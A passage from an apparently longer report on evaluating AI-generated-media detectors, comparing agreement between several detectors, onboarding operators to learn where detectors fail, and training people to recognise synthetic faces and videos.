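A test result applies only to the version of the detector that was tested. After an update, the organisation should run the same items again and list every verdict that has changed, because the total number of errors can stay the same or fall even if the new version misjudges items that the old one got right.

Vendors don't always announce updates, so a team could run the same 20 or 30 files every month and compare the scores with the previous month's. If the scores change, the vendor has probably changed the software, and the team should run the full test.

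When a new generator becomes popular, staff can add 10 or 20 of its fakes to their test set, in both original and re-posted versions. They also need recent authentic media, because phones and editing apps change too.

### Documentation and the TRIED benchmark

Developers already have some of the information an operator would otherwise have to work out by testing. An operator needs to know what kinds of media the training data contained, when the developer last updated the tool, and which formats, quality levels and languages the developer tested. Developers should report error rates separately for each category, and for authentic and fake items. This information would show an operator where to start a local test, though it would not replace one. If the developer never tested recordings in Amharic, an Ethiopian newsroom should test those first.

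Few tools provide all this. WITNESS staff found in 2024 that most online detectors disclosed too little about their development for users to interpret the results. In 2026, Deshmukh and colleagues still described limited public documentation among commercial services, and 17 of the 24 open-source detectors in their study had no accompanying paper. *Fusion Under Component Failure* excluded commercial detectors from its tests because the companies do not disclose their models or training data, so nobody can audit or reproduce a score. Published accuracy figures may also be unreliable. Ali notes that the developers of Community Forensics claimed 89.2% accuracy, while a later independent test found 75%.

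WITNESS has proposed a standard for developers, the Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection (TRIED) Benchmark, which is a checklist rather than a collection of test files. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025) sets out six criteria. A tool should handle media in the form in which they circulate, explain its results and limits, be usable and affordable for its intended users, work fairly across languages and groups of people, stay up to date, and work alongside other verification methods.

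The criteria come from cases that WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force analysed between March 2023 and April 2025. The force passes suspicious media from journalists and fact-checkers to forensic experts. In a 2026 conference version of the work, anlen and Wojciak say they also interviewed the experts and fact-checkers.

Many of the cases involved material that detectors handle badly. A video that supposedly showed the president of the Philippines taking cocaine was too poor in quality for the tools to be useful. Loud music obscured the evidence in a recording attributed to Georgia's president. Detectors gave inconclusive results on a walkie-talkie conversation from Sudan's civil war, because radio speech often has a different frequency range from the training data. In another case, a fact-checker could not use a voice tool because it required programming in Python. A Ghanaian vice-presidential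 candidate called a video of his speech a deepfake. The experts concluded that it was authentic but found this hard to demonstrate, since proving that nobody manipulated a file is harder than finding a manipulation.

anlen and Wojciak ask developers to test their tools on real cases before release, with outside testers from different regions. They want developers to tell users about updates, say when an item falls outside what the tool can handle, avoid labels such as "real" and "fake", and withdraw tools they no longer maintain. They recommend a standard factsheet for every detector, because there are no settled guidelines on what developers should disclose. They would keep it general, however, since precise details of the training data could help people evade the tool. That is a reasonable compromise, and error rates by category can probably stay on the public side of it, although they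 too would tell an adversary where to look.

Developers complete the checklist themselves. It has 59 statements, each worth up to three points, and a total above 143 out of 177 earns the rating "truly effective". The eight statements about testing are worth only 24 points, so a developer could score nothing on them and still earn that rating with 153. The checklist also sets no maximum error rate. An operator can use it as a list of questions for a vendor, but a high score does not show that a tool is accurate. In *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*, the British government announced a framework with consistent standards for assessing detectors, which may eventually give buyers measurements they can compare.

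### When several detectors agree

Operators who doubt one detector often try another. Ali measured how much this helps, using three open-source classifiers, Hive, and OpenAI's SynthID watermark reader. The test images were 200 fakes made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and posted on X in April 2026, and 200 genuine photographs uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014.

| Detectors that must flag an image | AI images caught, of 200 | Genuine photographs flagged, of 200 |
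|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 196 | 56 |
| At least 2 | 183 | 4 |
| At least 3 | 138 | 0 |
| At least 4 | 34 | 0 |
| All 5 | 0 | 0 |

Requiring a second flag cut the false-positive rate from 28% to 2% and lost only 13 of the fakes. This is good evidence that agreement can help, but the test was fairly easy. All the fakes came from one generator, which Hive seems to have been trained to recognise, and the photographs predate the AI processing in current phones. Ali also did not check whether one detector with a stricter threshold would have done as well.

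Agreement between detectors is stronger evidence when they make their mistakes independently. On Ali's full set of 2,000 genuine photographs, one classifier wrongly flagged 16.8% and another 5.5%. If their errors had been independent, they would both have flagged about 18 of the same photographs. The overlap was almost twice that, with 33 photographs receiving two flags, nearly all from this pair.

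In the earlier example, the moderation team's detector flagged 90 fakes and 95 real clips. Suppose the team runs these clips through a second detector with the same error rates. If the two detectors' errors are independent, the second will also flag 81 of the fakes and about five of the real clips, so 94% of the double flags will be right. If the second is a near copy of the first, it will flag all 185 again, and only 49% will be right, as before. If it repeats half of the first one's false alarms and flags 86 of the fakes, 64% will be right. Moderators cannot tell these cases apart on the screen, which shows only that both tools flagged the clip.

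Detectors commonly make the same mistakes because their developers often train on the same collections. Gazis and colleagues point out that many detectors learn features of a particular dataset instead of general signs of manipulation. *Fusion Under Component Failure* describes another cause, which Ojha and colleagues identified. A classifier trained to separate real from fake may treat "real" as the default for anything unfamiliar, including the output of a new generator. Several such detectors would all label the same new fake as real, so agreement that an item is authentic deserves particular suspicion.

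Research on AI-written text supports this. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that two detectors' false alarms on human writing were independent, but their misses on AI text were moderately correlated (0.27 on one collection and 0.18 on another, where 0 means no relationship). Misses overlapped much more between two detectors from the same developer. Pangram 4, one of the pair, missed 36% of the texts the other had missed and only 4% of those the other had caught. Treating their results as separate evidence would count much of the same evidence twice.

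An organisation can use its own test set to measure how much two detectors' errors overlap. It takes the items that the first detector got wrong and counts how many the second also got wrong. The best second detector may be a slightly less accurate one that makes different mistakes. A watermark reader uses a different kind of evidence from a classifier, so its errors should be more independent. In Ali's test, however, OpenAI's reader found SynthID in only 36 of the 200 AI images and in none of the photographs. All 36 dated from 25 April or later, probably because OpenAI had only just started to add the mark.

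When two classifiers give conflicting results on whether AI made an item, at least one is wrong. The operator's test records may show which is usually right about that kind of item. If they don't, the conflict is a reason to look for other evidence rather than take a majority vote among more tools. In one of WITNESS's cases, several detectors gave conflicting results on a photograph. Experts traced related accounts, looked for images in a similar style, and established that the photograph was authentic. A classifier and a watermark reader, however, can give conflicting results without either being wrong, since a fake may carry no watermark.

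### What a test cannot sample

Every test uses existing media. Microsoft, one of the organisations behind the collection by Roca and colleagues, says the latest update was in spring 2026, so the collection cannot cover generators released since then. A local test set goes out of date in the same way, though its owners can add to it faster.

Adversaries are a harder problem because they do not choose their fakes at random. If a detector misses 2% of the fakes in a test, an operator can infer almost nothing from that figure about a fake that somebody chose because the detector missed it. An expert at Partnership on AI's 2020 workshop estimated that someone with unlimited access to a detector would need only a day to build a generator that could fool it. Roca and colleagues included 250 images designed to evade detectors, and some of these images also fool tools they were not designed for. Such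 images make a test more demanding, but an adversary can still look for a weakness that they don't cover.

False-positive rates are somewhat safer to rely on, because most people who take photographs are not trying to trigger a detector. But someone who wants to discredit a genuine picture may not need the detector to make a mistake. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes an attack in which a person uses a generator to make a similar synthetic image from a real one, has a detector correctly identify the copy as AI-made, and then uses that result to dispute the original. Measuring error rates would not reveal this attack to an operator, because the detector's result is correct.

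*Media Integrity and Authentication* also warns that the better detectors perform, the more confidence people will place in their output. A good result on a local test could likewise increase a team's confidence. That result justifies relying on the detector for routine material like that in the test, but not for a clip someone had a strong motive to fake.

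## Teaching operators where a detector is wrong

An organisation can test its detector to find out where it fails, but the people who use the detector every day still have to learn where those failures occur. They can learn slowly from their own mistakes, or someone can teach them during *onboarding*, the training they get before they start using the detector. Researchers have mostly studied this kind of teaching with other AI systems, including question-answering software, a traffic-light detector and an AI player in a computer game.

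### Lessons built around single cases

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, developed lessons in which people work out where an AI fails from well-chosen examples. Participants answered questions about Wikipedia passages. They could answer each question themselves or let an AI answer for them, without seeing its answer first. The researchers simulated the AI so that they knew exactly where it failed. The questions covered 11 topics, such as music, films and soccer, and the AI was always right on some and always wrong on the rest.

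In each lesson, the learner answered a question or left it to the AI, then saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and whether relying on the AI was the better choice. The learner then saw two comparison questions, one just inside the region and one just outside it, with a list of words typical of the region. Finally, the learner wrote down a rule, ideally one like "the AI is good at music".

After nine lessons, the 50 learners answered 15 new questions without feedback, with their own rules on the screen. Twenty-five learners had written correct rules. Another 14 had picked the wrong feature or made the rule too broad or too narrow, for example by writing that the AI was good at "people" when it was good at musicians. The other 11 had written irrelevant rules. In another version of the training, without the comparison questions or the word lists, only 14 of 50 people found the correct rules.

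The researchers scored answers from 0 to 100 by how well their words matched the correct answer. Learners who wrote correct rules averaged 62.8 and the others 53.5, though people careful enough to write a good rule may also be better at answering questions. The 50 learners together averaged 58.2, compared with 57.6 for a group that had no lessons but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Media operators normally see the detector's verdict, and this experiment did not test how much lessons help when the verdict is visible.

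Learners often failed to follow their own rules. Even those with correct rules averaged 53.4 on the questions they left to the AI. They would have scored close to 100 if they had left it questions only on the topics it was good at.

The software chooses cases on the assumption that people keep to their old habits unless a new item closely resembles one from a lesson. It picks the case that would prevent the most errors, then the next, and so on. In simulations with 30 lessons, learners ended up 6.4 percentage points below the best possible accuracy. The gap grew to 13.5 points when the software had no information about where the learners tended to go wrong. A trainer therefore needs records of operators' mistakes as well as the detector's, or some of the lessons will cover failures that operators already catch.

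### The IntegrAI algorithm

Because half of the learners had failed to describe the regions correctly, a second team tried to automate the descriptions. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) present IntegrAI, an algorithm that finds the regions, describes them in words and turns them into lessons. For each case, it outputs a rule *R*, where *R* = 0 means "ignore the AI" and *R* = 1 means "use the AI's answer as it is". The researchers also define *R* = 2, "combine the AI's answer with your own judgement", but leave it for future work, even though media operators often need to do this.

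Participants in the main experiment had to say whether blurred photographs taken from cars contained a traffic light. The algorithm works in five steps.

1. **Collect answers.** Twenty-five people judged photographs without the AI and then with it. The researchers recorded when people chose to use the AI's answer, which gave them *R*<sub>0</sub>, people's existing habit of reliance. They had such records for 400 photographs and trained a model on them to estimate how people would respond to the rest.
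2. **Find regions where people rely wrongly.** Software converts each photograph into a list of numbers, so that similar photographs lie close together. It then searches for groups of neighbouring photographs on which people would make fewer errors if they changed their habit.
3. **Describe each region.** A language model reads captions of 15 photographs from inside the region and five from outside, and writes a sentence that separates them.
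4. **Check the description.** The software looks for the photograph outside the region that best fits the sentence and the one inside that fits it worst. The language model rewrites the sentence with these counterexamples in view, and the check repeats.
5. **Teach the region.** Learners judge a photograph with the AI's answer on the screen and find out who was right. They then see the region's description, the advice to use or ignore the AI there, how accurate people and the AI are in that region, and more photographs from it. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

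In one example of the fourth step, the region contained pictures of empty motorways at night. The first description mentioned only motorways at night, because captions rarely mention what is absent from a picture. The software then found a busy city street at night that resembled the description, and the language model added to the description that the road was uncongested.

In the second step, the algorithm keeps a region only if it brings a large enough *gain*:

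*G* = Σ [*ℓ*(*y*, *h*<sub>0</sub>) − *ℓ*(*y*, *h*<sub>R</sub>)]

The sum covers every case in the region. For each case, *y* is the correct answer, *h*<sub>0</sub> is the person's answer under the old habit, and *h*<sub>R</sub> is their answer under the new rule. The loss *ℓ* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so *G* is the number of errors that the new rule would prevent. *G* must be at least *δ*. The region must also be neither too small nor too large, and the same advice must be right for most of the cases in it.

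Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on the traffic lights and on multiple-choice questions from subjects such as marketing, anatomy and statistics, with GPT-3.5 as the AI. Some participants also saw a recommendation beside each item to use or ignore the AI. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Condition | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
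| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People with the AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With onboarding and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| With recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

In the traffic-light task, onboarding raised the accuracy of people working with the AI by 5.4 percentage points (the paper's summary gives 5.2). With about 50 people in each group, this result was only just statistically significant. Onboarding made no difference on the multiple-choice questions.

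The descriptions of the regions may not have caused the improvement on the traffic lights, much of which may have come from practice with feedback. Another group practised with feedback on cases from regions that a different method had found, but received no descriptions. They reached 80.4%, and the gap of 2.2 points between the two kinds of training could easily be chance. Some of the descriptions were also too vague to guide anyone. One region was described as "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which fits almost any photograph taken from a car.

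### Why the lessons failed on the questions

Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons why onboarding did not help with the multiple-choice questions. GPT-3.5 was much more accurate than the participants, so they had less to gain from learning when to ignore it. Its explanations also often included a statement that it could not answer the question, which warned participants even without onboarding.

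The recommendations may have hurt performance. Participants who saw them without any lessons scored about 5 points lower than those with the AI alone and took six seconds longer per question. The difference in scores is weak evidence because it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. These participants may have scored lower because they had a second piece of advice to assess and had seen no examples to help them decide whether to believe it.

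Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) looked for other explanations in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*. They first checked whether language models have failure regions worth teaching, using two measures. *Coverage* is the share of the AI's errors that fall in a region. The *error ratio* is the number of wrong answers in the region divided by the number of right ones. A region with low coverage is hardly worth remembering, and a rule about a region with a low error ratio will make people reject many right answers.

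The moderation team from the earlier worked example can calculate coverage and error ratio for videos made by using a phone to record another screen. Of the detector's 105 errors, 60 are on these recordings, so coverage is 57%. The detector misclassifies 60 of the recordings and classifies 140 correctly, so the error ratio is 0.43. Stringham and colleagues used a minimum of 0.5, but they stress that the right figure depends on how serious a mistake would be. A region that accounts for more than half of all errors is probably worth teaching even if its error ratio is only 0.43.

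They found such regions, so the failure was not due to a lack of things to teach. On a set of school mathematics problems, five kinds of problem met the minimum for GPT-3.5, accounting for 38% of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o, only one kind did, accounting for 11% of its errors. As an AI improves, there may be less that a short course can usefully teach.

IntegrAI was poor at finding the regions. Stringham and colleagues had a language model score, from 1 to 5, how well each method's descriptions matched regions the researchers already knew. IntegrAI averaged between 2.4 and 3.25, depending on the AI and the subject. Descriptions that score 3 often leave out something essential. A simpler method, which gives a language model all the wrong answers and asks what they have in common, scored from about 2.2 to almost 4.5.

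They also argue that team accuracy is the wrong measure of teaching, because someone may correctly decide to ignore the AI and still get the question wrong if they don't know the answer. In their experiment, 20 people said whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, learned descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses, and then judged the questions again. Eighteen got better at predicting where it would fail. The result is encouraging, but the participants were doctoral students and their friends, the experiment had no untrained comparison group, and everyone had seen the questions before.

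The lessons also made participants' predictions less accurate in some subjects. Accuracy fell from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios, and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Participants seem to have applied descriptions that did not fit these questions. An operator could likewise learn a correct rule about a detector and apply it to the wrong clips.

A journalist who has learned to disregard a detector's flag on a certain kind of photograph still doesn't know whether the photograph is genuine, so training also has to teach another way to check.

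### Planted failures in a computer game

People who know where an AI fails can do more than ignore it there. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) describe an experiment from a programme on explainable AI funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Participants played a version of the strategy game StarCraft 2 in which they commanded marines against waves of enemies and could choose when to let an AI help. The researchers had planted failures in the AI so that it performed badly in about a third of the waves. One failure made the AI stop attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

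Participants played with the AI, studied explanations of its actions in recorded games, and played again. An experimenter took them through the explanations, which they read aloud and discussed. Afterwards, they were better at choosing when to use the AI. Many also worked around its weaknesses, for example by moving their own marines to lure enemies out of the bottom left quarter. Druce and colleagues found no significant improvement without the explanations, although practice may have contributed to the later scores.

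An operator can sometimes work around a detector's weakness too, for instance by testing the original upload instead of a re-posted copy.

Some participants resisted what they were taught. They saw a few bad failures, decided that the AI was terrible and hardly wanted to use it again. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human player would fail that way. Many described the AI as if it were a person, saying, for instance, that it was scared of big enemies. Operators could easily resist the explanation that Skyra's verdicts depended on whether a clip ended at exactly five seconds. A trainer would do better to show them the same clip at two lengths, with the two verdicts side by side, than to ask them to take it on trust.

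### A lesson for an image detector

Suppose a newsroom's image detector flags most lightly retouched genuine photographs, as some of the detectors in NewsGuard's test did. The newsroom's own test set contains 60 flagged images that look lightly retouched. Of these, 40 are genuine and 20 are fake, so the detector is right about only a third of them.

Before training, staff accept the flag on 36 of these 60 images, 24 genuine and 12 fake, and so make 24 errors. They judge the other 24 images themselves with 75% accuracy, which adds 6 errors for a total of 30. If they ignored the flag and judged all 60 images with the same accuracy, they would make 15 errors. A rule of *R* = 0 for this region would therefore bring a gain of 15, well above the minimum of 2 that Mozannar and colleagues used when they tested their algorithm.

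The lesson could start with a portrait of a mayor that the detector rates "91% AI". The learner decides whether the portrait is genuine and can use the detector's answer. If they call it a fake, the trainer shows them the camera original, which proves that the portrait is genuine. The mayor's office had brightened it, and the phone had blurred the background.

The learner might conclude that the detector is bad at portraits, so the trainer adds two comparison cases. One is a retouched landscape that the detector wrongly flags, which shows that the failure isn't limited to portraits. The other is an AI-generated portrait that it correctly flags, which shows that a flag on a portrait can be right. The learner then writes a better rule: "If a photo looks brightened or smoothed, or its background has an artificial blur, I can't conclude much from a flag. I need the original file or another picture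 of the same scene."

The next photograph has the same light retouching, but someone has also removed a person from it. The detector correctly flags this one too, though to the learner it looks just like the harmless ones. This case is meant to keep learners who have been taught to ignore the flag from treating the photograph as genuine. The rule to ignore the flag covers only flagged images, so it also gives learners no reason to trust the detector when it clears an image.

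The lesson should end with a test on images the learner has not seen, including flagged photographs with no sign of retouching, where a flag deserves more weight. Without these photographs, the trainer couldn't tell whether learners had understood where the detector is wrong or had started to ignore it altogether. The lesson should also name the version of the detector it was based on.

### When someone wants the detector to fail

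Operators can learn a failure region only if someone can describe it, it lasts long enough to be worth learning, and operators can recognise it in a new item. The planted failures in the game met all three conditions by design. Failures in media detectors often do not, and an adversary can make each condition harder to meet.

Real failures can be hard to describe even when nobody is trying to hide them. Before simulating an AI for their 2021 experiment, Mozannar and colleagues analysed the errors of a leading question-answering model and found only a few small failure regions. Many of the detector errors in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* had no visible feature in common. An adversary who adds faint noise to a fake can cause an error with no visible sign, which no trainer could describe in a rule.

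A region where the detector is wrong may also disappear before the lesson about it has been useful enough to justify the work of preparing it. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), a study of how people judge synthetic faces, recommends examples tied to particular generators partly because trainers can update them as generators change. But an adversary can make a lesson about a detector outdated just by switching to another generator, while a trainer who wants to update it first has to collect new fakes, test the detector on them and find out how operators respond to its verdicts.

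Some failure regions depend on facts an operator can't see in the picture, such as how many times platforms have compressed it. Background information about the picture may help. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023), participants used advice from an AI to decide whether to land a probe on Mars. In one of two experiments, each with 90 participants, the AI was right only 60% of the time and failed under a condition participants did not know about. Those who first received information about the weather, the satellites and the probe's angle of entry were better at working out where the AI failed.

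For a media operator, the equivalent would be to see where a file came from, what device made it and how many platforms it has passed through, and then see the detector's score. An adversary can remove much of this information by taking a screenshot, stripping the metadata or posting the file from a new account.

People outside the newsroom who learn that its staff discount flags on lightly retouched photographs can also exploit the rule by giving their fakes the same brightened, smoothed look. Suppose the newsroom receives 60 more fakes made this way and the detector flags 54 of them. Together with the 60 flagged images in the earlier example, there are now 114 flagged images of this kind, of which 74 are fake, so the flags are right 65% of the time instead of 33%. Staff who still follow the rule will be discounting flags that are mostly correct, and they will notice only if they keep checking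 the flagged images by other means and recording the results.

There seems to be no published trial of this kind of onboarding with a media detector, although a small or recent one would be easy to miss. The nearest is an experiment in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), which covered fake reviews, satellite images and birds. Its 225 participants made better decisions when they could read how the AI performed on particular groups of items. The descriptions helped them notice its failures and rely on it more where it was accurate. However, Mozannar and colleagues point out that the AI systems and the descriptions were simulated, so nobody was adapting the fake reviews to evade detection.

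Researchers still regard the question as open. *Fooling the Mind Twice* lists detector-assisted judgement and appropriate reliance as topics for future deepfake research, and Anthis and colleagues call for experiments on whether people can easily learn uneven patterns of AI error. A useful trial with a media detector would compare the lessons with an equal amount of practice and feedback, since practice alone may explain much of the traffic-light result. Some of the test images should be fakes made by people who have read the lessons and are trying to exploit them.

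## Training people to judge media without the detector

Operators who set aside a detector's verdict usually judge the clip by watching and listening closely. Their judgement is useful as a second source of evidence if it is better than chance and they make mistakes on different clips than the detector does, as often happened in Groh's experiment.

Suppose one of the moderators in the earlier worked example reviews the 185 flagged clips, of which 90 are fake. Without the detector, this moderator would label half of all fakes as fake, but also a fifth of all real clips, and these errors are unrelated to the detector's. The moderator would therefore suspect 45 of the flagged fakes and 19 of the 95 flagged real clips. Of these 64 suspected clips, 70% are fake, compared with 49% of all flagged clips. If the moderator guessed instead, on average 49% of the suspected clips would be fake.

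The same moderator would be a poor safeguard against fakes that the detector misses. After the evasion in that example, the 1,860 clips that the detector clears include 55 fakes. The moderator would suspect about 28 of them along with 361 real clips, so only 7% of the suspected clips would be fake.

### What people can do without training

In 2024, Diel and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 56 papers on how well people detect deepfakes. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro, 2026) reports its main results, which are that manipulated videos are harder to identify than authentic ones and that brief training or feedback brings only modest gains.

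Newer studies show the same gap between real and fake videos. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, Chen and Goh (2026) asked 195 people aged 21 to 40 to judge two real and two fake videos of public figures. Participants in *Fooling the Mind Twice* judged 40 videos from each of its two collections. Soprano and colleagues took 48 videos from each of two other collections and had ten people judge each video.

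| Study and material | Real videos accepted | Fakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Goh, public figures | 79% | 72% |
| *Fooling the Mind Twice*, first collection | 76% | 51% |
| *Fooling the Mind Twice*, second collection | 72% | 47% |
| Soprano and colleagues, clips of about 7 seconds | 78% | 45% |
| Soprano and colleagues, clips of about 56 seconds | 78% | 63% |

People accepted real videos at about the same rate in all five tests, but the share of fakes they caught varied widely. Chen and Goh's participants may have done best because they knew how the people in the videos normally look and speak. None of the three studies recruited professional verifiers, so experienced operators could do better.

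### Better judgement or more suspicion

If people catch more fakes after a course, they may have become better judges or only more suspicious. Psychologists separate the two with *signal detection theory*. It assumes that each item gives a person a stronger or weaker impression of being fake, and that the person answers "fake" when the impression passes a personal cut-off, much as a detector flags scores above its threshold. *Sensitivity* is how well these impressions separate fakes from real items. *Response bias* is a tendency to favour one answer, which depends on where the person sets the cut-off.

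Let *H* be the share of fakes a person catches and *F* the share of real items they wrongly flag. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.2) = −0.84. If the impressions from real and fake items follow bell curves of equal width, then

sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

bias *c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]/2

A *d′* of 0 means the person can't tell fakes from real items at all. A positive *c* means they lean towards "real", and a negative *c* means they lean towards "fake". The table shows an operator's results on 100 fake and 100 real clips, with two possible outcomes of a course.

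| | Fakes caught | Real clips flagged | Accuracy | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 50 | 20 | 65% | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Only more suspicious | 70 | 38 | 66% | 0.83 | −0.11 |
| Better at telling them apart | 70 | 20 | 75% | 1.37 | 0.16 |

In both cases, the trainer could truthfully say that the operator now catches 70% of fakes instead of 50%. But added suspicion does much more harm in an ordinary queue than in a balanced test. In the moderation team's queue of 100 fakes and 1,900 real clips, the operator would judge 78.5% of the clips correctly before the course and only 62.4% after becoming more suspicious.

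According to Superinteressante's *Treino de 5 minutos já ajuda a identificar rostos falsos*, a Brazilian report of a British experiment, people with ordinary face-recognition ability caught 30% of synthetic faces without training. A separate group caught 51% after a five-minute lesson on flaws such as odd teeth and hairlines. Among people with exceptional ability, the figures were 41% without training and 64% with it. Judging the training also requires the error rate on real faces, because the trained groups could have got these results by rejecting more faces of every kind.

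### Seeing the same videos again

*Fooling the Mind Twice* tested whether people improve when they learn the right answer. After each video, participants found out whether it was real or fake, without an explanation. They then judged the same 40 videos again in a new order. Accuracy rose from 63% to 68% on the first collection and from 60% to 68% on the second.

Nearly all of the improvement came from catching more fakes. The share of fakes that participants missed fell from 49% to 39% on the first collection and from 53% to 39% on the second, while the share of real videos they called fake stayed at about a quarter. Calculated from these average rates, *d′* rose from about 0.72 to 0.95 on the first collection and from 0.51 to 0.96 on the second, and *c* fell from about 0.33 to 0.19 on both. Participants therefore became better at telling the fake videos from the real ones in these collections,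 and somewhat more willing to answer "fake".

This doesn't show that they had learned a skill they could use on a new video, because they may have remembered some of the answers. Their memory was evidently poor, since about a third of their second answers were still wrong. Of their initially correct answers, they changed 18% to wrong ones on the first collection and 20% on the second.

### Lessons on synthetic faces

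*From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* provides better evidence of learning because its participants saw new images after training. The researchers first compared 500 synthetic faces from five generators with 500 photographs and sorted the visible flaws into the Deepfake Face Artifact Taxonomy (DFAT). The taxonomy covers the face, overall style, background, and accessories such as earrings. The lessons teach people to check the background and style first, then zoom in on the face and accessories.

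Each of the 524 participants took either a general or a specific lesson. The general lesson was a five-minute video on flaws in images from all five generators, followed by ten practice questions with explanations. The specific lesson was a video of one to three minutes and five questions about a single generator. Each participant was tested on one generator, and those who took a specific lesson were tested on the one they had studied. StyleGAN2, StyleGAN3 and GRAM-HD are generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older family of image generators. The table shows accuracy on single images, half of them real.

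| Generator | General lesson, before and after | Specific lesson, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 57% → 68% | 58% → 68% |
| StyleGAN3 | 65% → 72% | 65% → 79% |
| GRAM-HD | 73% → 77% | 70% → 83% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88% → 81% | 89% → 97% |
| GPT-5 | 75% → 76% | 82% → 94% |

The general lesson made participants too suspicious of some real faces. Those tested on GPT-5 images caught more fakes afterwards but also mistook more real photographs for fakes, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy on real photographs also fell in the StyleGAN3 and Stable Diffusion groups. It did not fall significantly in any group after the specific lessons, so most of the gains from those lessons probably came from participants getting better at telling real faces from fake ones.

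Another part of the experiment supports this. Participants saw a real face beside a synthetic one and had to pick the real one. Being more suspicious can't help with this task, because exactly one of the two faces is fake. Accuracy on StyleGAN3 faces still rose from 67% to 89% after the specific lesson and from 68% to 82% after the general one.

When 342 participants returned five months later, their accuracy had not fallen significantly. They repeated the test they had taken straight after training, but results were similar on a further set of new images. The experiment had no untrained group, so practice at the task may account for part of the original gain. Earlier research has also been inconsistent. The paper cites a study by Bray and colleagues in which people gained almost nothing from being told what flaws to look for.

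The largest reported gain comes from a face-training study in PNAS, announced in the Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026). Participants learned to use six general qualities (distinctiveness, memorability, proportion, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness) instead of looking for glitches. Amy Dawel, who led the research, explains in PetaPixel's *You’re Trying to Spot AI-Generated Faces Wrong* (2026) that AI faces tend to be more symmetrical, proportional and attractive. Untrained people often take these qualities as signs that a face is human.

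24tv.ua's *Ученые нашли способ научить людей распознавать сгенерированные лица лучше, чем алгоритмы*, a Russian-language report, describes training in which 45 people completed six blocks of 96 trials, much longer than a five-minute lesson. Before training, they could pick out an AI face shown with two real ones 41% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Rambler's *Психологи научили людей идеально отличать настоящие лица от нарисованных ИИ* reports an increase from 41.4% to 81.1%, with the best participants close to 100%. If both figures come from the three-face task, as seems likely, participants got better at telling AI faces from real ones, since being more suspicious would not help them choose which of the three was fake.

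A team in Canada repeated the result online, but the cause of the improvement is less clear because the two reports describe the training differently. Participants rated the faces on the six qualities, according to 24tv.ua, but according to Rambler they received no instructions and only learned the right answer after each judgement. An organisation copying the training would need to know which account is right, since hundreds of trials with feedback might work without the list of qualities.

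### Why lists of cues expire

Blinking is the best-known example of a cue that became less useful. In 2018, Siwei Lyu and two colleagues reported that people in early deepfake videos blinked too rarely, because the photographs used to train the generators seldom showed closed eyes. Developers could correct this by adding pictures of closed eyes to the training data, and people in later deepfakes blinked more naturally. An operator still relying on the old rule would then have taken normal blinking in a fake as a sign that it was real.

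Old test material can keep an outdated rule in use. In *Collab*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) study a video-annotation tool and quote a participant who looked for people who blinked too often or not at all. The study's videos came from existing research collections, including the widely used FaceForensics++ from 2019. The blinking cue may have worked on some of those clips but would still be a poor guide to new ones.

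The images sorted for DFAT show how much the cues differ between generators. Among faces with glasses, the two sides of the glasses did not match in more than half of the images from each of the three GANs, but in none of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5 or GPT-5. Mismatched earrings were just as common in the GAN images and absent from the GPT-5 images. More than half of the Stable Diffusion and GPT-5 faces looked too perfect, a flaw the researchers did not record in any GAN face. The exact rates are uncertain because each generator had only 100 images, and fewer showed glasses or earrings.

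Before training, people recognised GPT-5 faces more easily than StyleGAN2 faces, so newer fakes are not always harder to recognise. However, StyleGAN2's developers had trained it on the same collection that supplied the test's real photographs, which may have made its faces harder to tell from real ones. The GPT-5 images date from 2025, and images from its successors may not have the polished look that made these fakes recognisable.

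Nobody has yet shown that these lessons carry over to an unfamiliar generator. The DFAT experiment tested participants only on images from one generator. In a statement quoted by PetaPixel, Dawel acknowledges that her team still has to find out whether its training works beyond StyleGAN faces. General qualities such as symmetry might transfer better than specific flaws such as mismatched earrings. But the general DFAT lesson had poor results, and cues that don't fit a generator can make people reject genuine faces.

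This also limits the advantage of specific lessons. Participants trained on GPT-5 faces were tested on the same kind of faces, but an operator rarely knows which generator might have made a suspicious picture. To prepare for several generators, operators would have to learn several sets of cues and risk the same confusion as people who took the general lesson.

An adversary can make the cues even less useful by choosing the image. The experiments used ordinary generator output, but someone planning a fraud can generate 50 faces and keep one without visible flaws, or ask for a plain, asymmetrical face. An obvious flaw can still be good evidence of a fake, but the absence of flaws is only weak evidence that an image is authentic.

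### Source, place and context

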